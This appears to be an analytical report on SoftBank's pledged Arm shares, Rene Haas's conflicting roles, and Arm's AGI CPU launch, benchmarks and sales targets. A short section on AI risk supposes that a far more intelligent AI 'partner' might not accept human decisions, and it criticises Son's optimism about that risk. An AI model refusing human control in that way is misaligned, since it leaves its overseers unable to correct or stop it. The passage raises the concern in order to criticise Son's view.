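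The lenders hold 769 million Arm shares as security, about 72% of the company's total and more than four-fifths of SoftBank's stake. The debt is $26 per pledged share. Lenders would act long before Arm's share price fell that far, because a "significant decrease" in the shares' value can oblige the borrower to put up cash or repay early.

The loan is non-recourse, so if the borrower defaults, the lenders can take the pledged shares but can't pursue SoftBank Group itself for any shortfall. SoftBank would still lose control of Arm, because it would have only about 15% of the company left. Other shareholders could also lose money, because lenders trying to sell 72% of Arm would push the share price down.

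Arm's share price also affects SoftBank's other debts. Under one of its loan conditions, the net senior debt of SoftBank Group and certain subsidiaries must stay below 70% of the value of their listed shares and similar assets. Arm is the largest listed holding, and OpenAI was still unlisted in spring 2026. A fall in Arm's shares would therefore reduce how much SoftBank can borrow, even if the estimated value of its OpenAI stake did not fall.

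Stargate affects this arrangement mostly through investors' expectations. Arm earns little in royalties from Stargate, but its shares jumped the day after the project's launch, which raised the value of SoftBank's collateral.

### Integration or concentration

The argument for the plan is that the AI industry's profits could end up in chips, models, data centers or robots, and SoftBank will own some of each. Hwang and Lin, who rate the shares a buy, say that few other companies have invested in every layer. Ownership could also help chip designers learn early what OpenAI's models will need, and SoftBank could place the first large order for a new Arm chip for one of its data centers. Son can also point to the past year, when the net value of SoftBank's holdings more than doubled.

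The weakness is that all four businesses depend on spending on AI, so owning them spreads risk much less and one event could damage them all. If OpenAI's growth stalled, SoftBank's shares in it would lose value, and a tenant in Ohio might struggle to pay its rent. Investors would probably expect less demand for AI chips and sell Arm shares. The lenders could then ask for cash just when SoftBank would find it hardest to raise.

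Some lenders and analysts are already uneasy. In spring 2026, the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook on SoftBank to negative. SoftBank's BB+ rating was already just below investment grade, and the company faced a $32 billion funding gap over two years. The Next Web reported in May that sellers of existing OpenAI shares outnumbered buyers by about five to one in some markets. SoftBank still raised $11.87 billion in September after aiming for $10 billion, so many banks were still willing to lend. That same week, its shares fell as much as 13% in one day as calls to slow AI development set off a wider selloff of AI stocks.

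So far, the risks are more real than the benefits of integration. SoftBank has already borrowed the money and pledged the shares, while its chips, models and data centers barely work together yet. The strongest counterargument is that Arm would be valuable without any of this, and SoftBank could sell part of its stake if it had to, although it would be selling the only part of the plan it really controls.

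### Haas on both sides

Haas worked at Nvidia for seven years before he joined Arm in 2013. According to SoftBank Group's *Biography* (2025), he became a SoftBank director in June 2023. On 21 April 2026 he also became chief executive of SoftBank Group International, which oversees some of SoftBank's foreign subsidiaries. SoftBank Group's *SoftBank Announces Expanded Role for Rene Haas; Continues as Arm CEO* (2026) describes his task there as helping its chip and AI companies coordinate.

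Faisal (2026), in *Arm CEO Rene Haas Extends Contract Through 2033*, cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia's board approached Haas, a former Nvidia employee, in November as a possible successor to Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. Arm announced on 23 November that Haas had agreed to stay until 2033 and would become SoftBank's vice chairman. Udinmwen (2026), in *Arm just settled the biggest rumor swirling around its leadership*, treats the contract as ending speculation that he would leave. The contract also keeps Haas in charge of Arm for nearly half the period Son has allowed for his ¥1 quadrillion target.

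Haas's new post creates a conflict of interest that matters to the outside investors who own about 13% of Arm. He runs Arm, which sells SoftBank more than $200 million of design work a quarter, and he is now the second-ranking member of SoftBank's board. If SoftBank wanted Arm's best engineers for its own AI chip while Amazon wanted them to finish a new core, Haas should choose whichever is better for Arm as its chief executive, but his post as SoftBank's vice chairman would give him a reason to favor SoftBank.

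If SoftBank pays Arm too little, Arm's other shareholders in effect subsidize it. Overpaying would cost SoftBank little, because about $87 million of an extra $100 million would still belong to it through its stake in Arm, before tax. The higher revenue might also lift Arm's share price, which supports SoftBank's loan. SoftBank therefore has an incentive to overpay, but this isn't evidence that it does. Outsiders can't check whether the price is fair because Arm discloses the total but not the hours or rates behind it.

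Companies that license Arm's designs have a different worry. They discuss their future chips with Arm, and some of them compete with Ampere or Graphcore, which are probably among the companies Haas now coordinates. Arm has warned that "real or perceived conflicts" from its own move into chips could lead customers to withhold their plans or look for alternatives, and the warning also applies to Haas's second job. Licensing revenue from other customers has jumped recently, which suggests that few have left so far.

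In public, the companies have mostly disclosed the problem and stressed the advantages. Arm tells investors that SoftBank's interests may conflict with those of other shareholders, and it reports SoftBank's payments every quarter. SoftBank said in April that Haas's wider role would improve efficiency, but didn't explain who would decide when the two companies disagree. Haas says their interests overlap in data centers, energy and computing. That is reasonable as strategy, but it doesn't help much with setting a price, because one side's gain is the other's loss.

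### What they have said about danger

In his 2025 letter, Son wrote that intelligence without compassion and kindness cannot be trusted, and that an AI that surpassed people without empathy "could pose significant risks". He doubted that this would happen: "I do not, however, believe AI is that foolish." He reasoned that AI should live alongside people as a partner because humanity had created and nurtured it.

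That is a weak reason. A very capable system could understand human feelings perfectly and still not care about people. Being made by humans doesn't guarantee good intentions either. Developers try to train AI systems to behave well, but tests are needed to show whether that training works and keeps working as the systems grow more capable.

In 2026 Son dropped the warning and made the hope part of his definition. He wrote that ASI must operate "in harmony with human reason and morality" and be "guided by wisdom". He called it a tool, a colleague and a partner, and said he did not believe it would replace humans. Defining ASI this way doesn't make it safe, and Son didn't describe in either letter how anyone would test, limit or shut down such a system. "Tool", "colleague" and "partner" also imply different amounts of control, since people decide what a tool does, but a partner far more intelligent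 than they are might not accept their decisions.

In his July 2026 message to SoftBank's shareholders, Haas wrote about CPU demand, new products and revenue targets, but not about the risks of advanced AI. An investor report is an unlikely place to discuss those risks, so the omission is weak evidence about his views.

On 30 November 2026, five months after Son's second letter, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. SoftBank could still make money under such limits, because today's agents already need data centers and CPUs. But Son has promised shareholders that he will bring about ASI in his seventies, and OpenAI, which he relies on to build it, now says it might have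 to stop before reaching it.

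## Arm's move from licensing designs to selling chips

Arm left chipmaking to its customers for 35 years, but by the time it announced its own chip in March 2026, it was already doing most of the design work on some customers' chips. It sells its technology at four stages of completion, and customers can still choose any of them.

| Product | What Arm delivers | What the customer still does | Arm's income | Arm's main risk |
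|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | The commands a processor must understand | Designs the cores and the rest of the chip, then has it made | License fee and usually a lower royalty | The customer's own cores may beat Arm's |
| Ready-made core | A finished core design | Combines the cores with everything else on the chip | License fee and royalty | Paying to design a core that few customers want |
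| Compute subsystem | A tested bundle that makes up most of a chip | Adds the remaining parts and has the chip made | License fee and a higher royalty | A bigger engineering bill before any royalties arrive |
| Finished chip | The chip itself | Buys memory and servers | The full price, minus the cost of making it | Unsold stock, faults and supply shortages |

In his March interview with Thompson, Haas compared the compute subsystem to a boxed Lego Statue of Liberty, and the separate designs customers had been buying to loose bricks. He estimated that a subsystem contains about 95% of the design that goes into a chip and leaves out parts such as the memory controllers. Some customers told Arm that using a subsystem saved them a year or more, mostly in testing. Microsoft's Cobalt was probably the first server chip to use one.

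With a subsystem, the customer still pays for manufacturing and bears the loss on any chips it can't sell. When Arm sells the chip, it takes on that risk. Arm gave no price at the launch, but as a hypothetical example, if a server CPU sells for $5,000 and Arm's royalty is 5%, Arm earns $250 and has almost no costs. If Arm sells the same chip itself and spends $2,500 making it, it keeps $2,500, but it loses $2,500 on every chip that nobody buys.

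Haas acknowledged to Thompson that inventory, returns and failures at customers' sites were new to Arm. He had hired managers from Broadcom, Marvell and Nvidia who knew the business, and operating costs had been growing by about 25% a year. He said this growth would now taper off. In the quarter to September 2026, Arm's adjusted operating costs rose 19%, according to 凤凰网.

### How the plan came out

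Arm's plan to sell chips first became public at a trial in December 2024. Arm had sued Qualcomm, a phone chip designer and one of its largest customers, over the terms of its licenses. Qualcomm's lawyers showed the jury a document for Arm's board that discussed selling chips. Haas testified that Arm was not in that business but that he was always considering possible strategies. The jury mostly sided with Qualcomm.

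In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that Arm would launch a server CPU that year and had signed up Meta as a customer. Haas came close to confirming the plan in July, when he said Arm was deliberately investing more in the possibility of building chiplets (small chips that fit together into a larger one) or complete products. Arm launched the CPU on 24 March 2026, later than the newspaper had reported, with Meta as a customer.

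Arm's executives disagree about when the project began. Haas told Thompson that Meta was considering a compute subsystem and that talks about a whole chip took place around mid-2025, "not that long ago". Mohamed Awad, who runs Arm's cloud AI business, said Meta had asked for a finished chip about three years before the launch, according to The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU*.

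The talks almost certainly started before mid-2025, because the Financial Times had already reported the Meta deal by then. A chip this complex also usually takes well over a year to design, manufacture and test, even with a subsystem as a starting point. Meta probably raised the idea in 2023 and settled the terms much later, and Haas may have been describing only the last stage of the talks.

### The Arm AGI CPU

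The chip is a server processor that runs ordinary programs, though its name alludes to artificial general intelligence. According to Arm's launch announcement (2026), it has up to 136 Neoverse V3 cores and a power rating of 300 watts. The cores are one generation newer than those in Nvidia's Grace. TSMC makes the chip with its 3-nanometer process.

The Next Platform could not work out from Arm's picture of the chip how the designers had arrived at 136 cores. The headline of a later Tom's Hardware article, *Hot Chips 2026*, describes two chiplets with 70 cores each, or 140 in total, so Arm presumably switches four off. Chip designers often include spare cores so that they can still sell a chip when a few are faulty.

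Each core runs one program thread at a time. Many x86 cores can run two, which then compete for the same resources, and Arm argues that its simpler design keeps performance steady under heavy load. The chip supports up to 3 terabytes of standard server memory, according to xpu.pub, while Nvidia's Vera uses a low-power type. Haas told Thompson that standard memory was a bit cheaper and allowed more capacity. He also said that it was running short.

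Awad, in *Announcing Arm AGI CPU*, described a reference rack that air can cool:

- one blade (a thin server): 2 chips × 136 cores = 272 cores
- one rack: 30 blades × 272 cores = 8,160 cores
- chips per rack: 30 × 2 = 60
- power for the chips: 60 × 300 W = 18 kW

The CPUs account for half of the rack's 36-kilowatt power limit, and the rest must cover memory, networking, fans and power conversion. Because the racks are air-cooled, an operator can put them in spare space that lacks the liquid cooling a Grace Blackwell rack needs. For customers who want more chips in less space, the server maker Supermicro has a 200-kilowatt liquid-cooled design that holds 336 of them.

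### Twice the performance per rack?

Arm claimed at the launch that a rack of its chips would do more than twice the work of an x86 rack. According to the small print in Awad's post, the figure was an internal estimate. TechSpot wrote that such claims needed a lot of outside validation, and that the analyst firm Signal65 was already looking into them.

Signal65's October 2026 report used a method that Arm had developed with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI, according to Uko's *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack* (2026). Across seven tasks typical of AI agents, Arm's chip was on average 20% faster than AMD's EPYC 9755, and a rack of Arm's chips was nearly twice as fast. Arm (2026) calls these benchmarks independent. That is generous, because Signal65 ran no hardware tests of its own, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Arm bemutatta új AGI CPU-ját* (2026), and two of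 the companies that helped with the method are customers for the chip.

Most of the rack's advantage comes from the Arm chip's lower power draw. AMD rates its EPYC chip at 500 watts, and xpu.pub calculated that five Arm chips fit into the power budget of three EPYCs. Multiplying that five-to-three ratio by 1.2 gives 2.0, which is Arm's result.

One test accounts for much of the 20% average lead. Arm's chip was 97% faster at fastText, Meta's text-sorting program. It was 13% faster at SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, but 12% slower on the MySQL database and 5% slower on Milvus, another database. Without fastText, the average lead would shrink to between 7% and 10%, depending on the kind of average. A rack would still be about 1.8 times as fast, so the claim doesn't depend much on Arm having the faster chip. It does depend on real servers drawing about as much power as the comparison assumes.

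Arm's choice of the EPYC 9755 for comparison is a bigger problem. That chip came out in 2024 and has 128 cores, while AMD also sells the 192-core EPYC 9965 and follows it with the 256-core Venice. The only published comparison with the 9965 that Arm has stressed is limited to how quickly a CPU can create a sandbox, the sealed-off space in which an agent runs code. 陶 (2026), in *智能体AI重写CPU考卷*, reports that Arm's chip cut this delay by up to 45%.

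AMD says in *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* that, within 100 kilowatts, racks of its EPYC 9965 do 2.37 times as much work as racks of Nvidia's Arm-based Vera, and that Venice does 3.3 times as much. These figures don't cover Arm's own chip, and AMD has as much reason as Arm to pick flattering tests. Still, with both sides claiming to be more than twice as good, buyers should wait for independent tests.

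### Haas's case for a chip

At the launch, Haas said a one-gigawatt AI data center now has about 30 million CPU cores and will need at least 120 million once AI agents are common. Some growth is very likely, but 120 million is hard to reconcile with the power needs of Arm's own hardware. At 8,160 cores per rack, 120 million cores would fill about 14,700 racks. If each rack used its full 36 kilowatts, together they would use 529 megawatts, more than half of the site's power.

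Futurum's *Arm's $15 Billion CPU Opportunity Hinges on Agentic Data Center Design* reached a similar conclusion. Futurum's analysts calculated that Arm's forecast implied about seven CPU servers for every GPU server, but they expected the ratio of CPUs to GPUs to move back toward one to one. Unless CPUs become far more efficient, the forecast also conflicts with Haas's point that operators don't want to take power from their GPUs.

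Arm also claims that its chip can save up to $10 billion in construction and equipment costs per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene cost about $26 billion per gigawatt in total, including its very expensive GPUs. A different CPU could not plausibly save 40% of that. The claim might make sense for a future data center with several times as many CPUs, but it has little bearing on Stargate's present sites.

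Haas says, more simply, that Arm acted now because Meta asked it to. Meta had many engineers working on its own AI accelerators and decided that finishing a CPU was not the best use of their time. Meta also let Arm sell the CPU to others. This is a better reason than a forecast because a large buyer had committed before Arm took on the risk. However, Futurum points out that Meta has also agreed to buy CPUs from AMD and Nvidia.

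The chip is also meant for companies too small to design their own. Haas gave the example of SAP, a business software company that runs its database on Amazon's Arm-based CPUs and would like to run it on Arm machines in its own buildings. Before this chip, he said, "there was no option at all". That is an exaggeration, because Ampere sold Arm-based server CPUs to any buyer. According to The Next Platform, Ampere went rather quiet after Arm's owner, SoftBank, bought it, so SoftBank helped create the gap that Arm is now filling.

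The research firm TrendForce found that x86 still had nearly 90% of the server CPU market in 2025 (cited in 彦秋, 2026, *用AGI CPU切入智能体AI基础设施，Arm押注"机架效率"的胜负手*). Arm's figure of more than 50% covers only the top cloud companies. Unless those companies buy less than a fifth of all servers, the two figures must also measure different things. Either way, Arm has the most to gain from buyers that don't design their own chips.

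### Competing with customers

Companies that license Arm's designs now compete with the supplier that sets their royalties. Nvidia is the most important case because it sells its Vera CPU in racks without GPUs as well as with its own accelerators. A data center operator that wants only CPUs can therefore buy Nvidia's chip or Arm's.

Haas told Thompson there was room for both Arm's chip and Nvidia's Vera. He said Nvidia designed Vera mainly to feed data to its Rubin GPUs, and that its CPU rack was a huge liquid-cooled machine with 256 chips, whereas Arm's first rack for Meta was smaller and air-cooled. Arm weakened this distinction on launch day by announcing the 336-chip liquid-cooled design. A stronger argument for his view is that Arm collects a royalty on Vera, so it earns something whichever chip the operator buys.

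Haas was relaxed about the cloud companies too. He would like Amazon to buy the chip but would not be heartbroken if it never did, and he noted that Google makes its own AI accelerators and still buys many Nvidia GPUs. Investors had raised the same worry about compute subsystems in 2023. Haas told them that customers would buy a subsystem if it helped them and ignore it if it didn't, and many bought one. But a chip designer can use a subsystem in its own product, while a finished chip can replace that product.

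More than 50 companies gave Arm supportive statements for the launch. Nvidia and Amazon praised their partnerships with Arm in theirs but did not mention the new chip. Qualcomm was not among the companies that gave statements. In March 2025, Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm had complained about Arm to competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and South Korea. Qualcomm accused Arm of restricting access to technology it had long licensed openly, to help its own move into chips. Arm denied this. South Korean officials inspected Arm's Seoul office that November.

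Haas told Thompson that Qualcomm, like several other chip designers, had no competing product on the market. His reply was fair about competition in March 2026, but it doesn't answer the complaint about access. If Arm made it harder for a licensee to develop a server chip, the lack of that chip would be part of the problem.

### What OpenAI is buying

Arm named OpenAI as a customer on launch day, along with Cloudflare, SAP, SK Telecom and others. Awad published a statement from Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of industrial compute, saying the chip would strengthen "the orchestration layer that coordinates large scale AI workloads". That fits Haas's later remark that OpenAI wanted the chip mostly for head nodes.

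At an industry conference in October 2026, the Korean companies FuriosaAI and Rebellions demonstrated systems that pair the Arm AGI CPU with their own accelerators. In FuriosaAI's system, the CPU manages AI agents and runs the tools they call, while the accelerators run the AI model.

In October 2025, The Information reported that Arm was developing a CPU to work alongside the accelerator that OpenAI designs with Broadcom. No separate OpenAI CPU has appeared publicly since. The Next Platform wrote that OpenAI was "right behind" Meta in asking Arm for finished chips, so the reported CPU was most likely the Arm AGI CPU, or perhaps a later version. Neither Arm nor OpenAI has confirmed this.

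Neither has named a Stargate site that will receive the chip. Oracle, which owns the hardware at five of the seven US sites, gave Arm a supportive statement but is not a named customer. Abilene's Grace Blackwell racks already contain CPUs, and the Ohio campus is reserved for Nvidia's systems. The chip will most likely go wherever OpenAI installs its Broadcom accelerators, which could be in a Stargate data center or in rented space elsewhere.

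OpenAI's order could be worth far more to Arm than royalties from Nvidia's machines. A gigawatt of OpenAI's accelerators would take about 159,000 Arm AGI CPUs if it needed as many Arm cores as a gigawatt of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems. At a hypothetical price of $5,000 each, Arm would receive nearly $800 million before manufacturing costs, compared with $60 million in royalties from the Nvidia systems, even at $200 per Grace CPU. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many chips it has ordered, and its accelerators may need fewer cores.

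### Orders and the 2031 target

Arm has orders from several customers that extend into 2027, 凤凰网 reported in November 2026. Arm expects up to $2 billion in revenue from the chip over fiscal 2027 and 2028, which end in March of those years. It said it was more confident of this than it had been 90 days earlier, and it is adding production capacity.

The first commercial deliveries are due between January and March 2027. In July, Arm was preparing to ship by the end of 2026, according to *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028* (Wang, 2026). This looks like a short delay, unless Arm counts shipments and commercial deliveries differently. Wang also reports that Arm will list chip sales separately from fiscal 2028, which will make them much easier to track.

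Arm has told investors to expect $15 billion in chip revenue in fiscal 2031, about three times its entire revenue in the year to March 2026. Even if the whole $2 billion arrived in fiscal 2028, chip sales would have to almost double in each of the next three years to reach that target.

At $5,000 per chip, Arm would have to sell 3 million chips a year, with a total of 408 million cores, to bring in $15 billion. If data centers do come to need 120 million cores per gigawatt, those chips would be enough for 3.4 gigawatts of new capacity, a modest share of what the industry plans to build. At today's 30 million cores per gigawatt, Arm would have to supply every CPU in 13.6 gigawatts of new data centers each year, more than the planned capacity of all seven Stargate sites in the United States.
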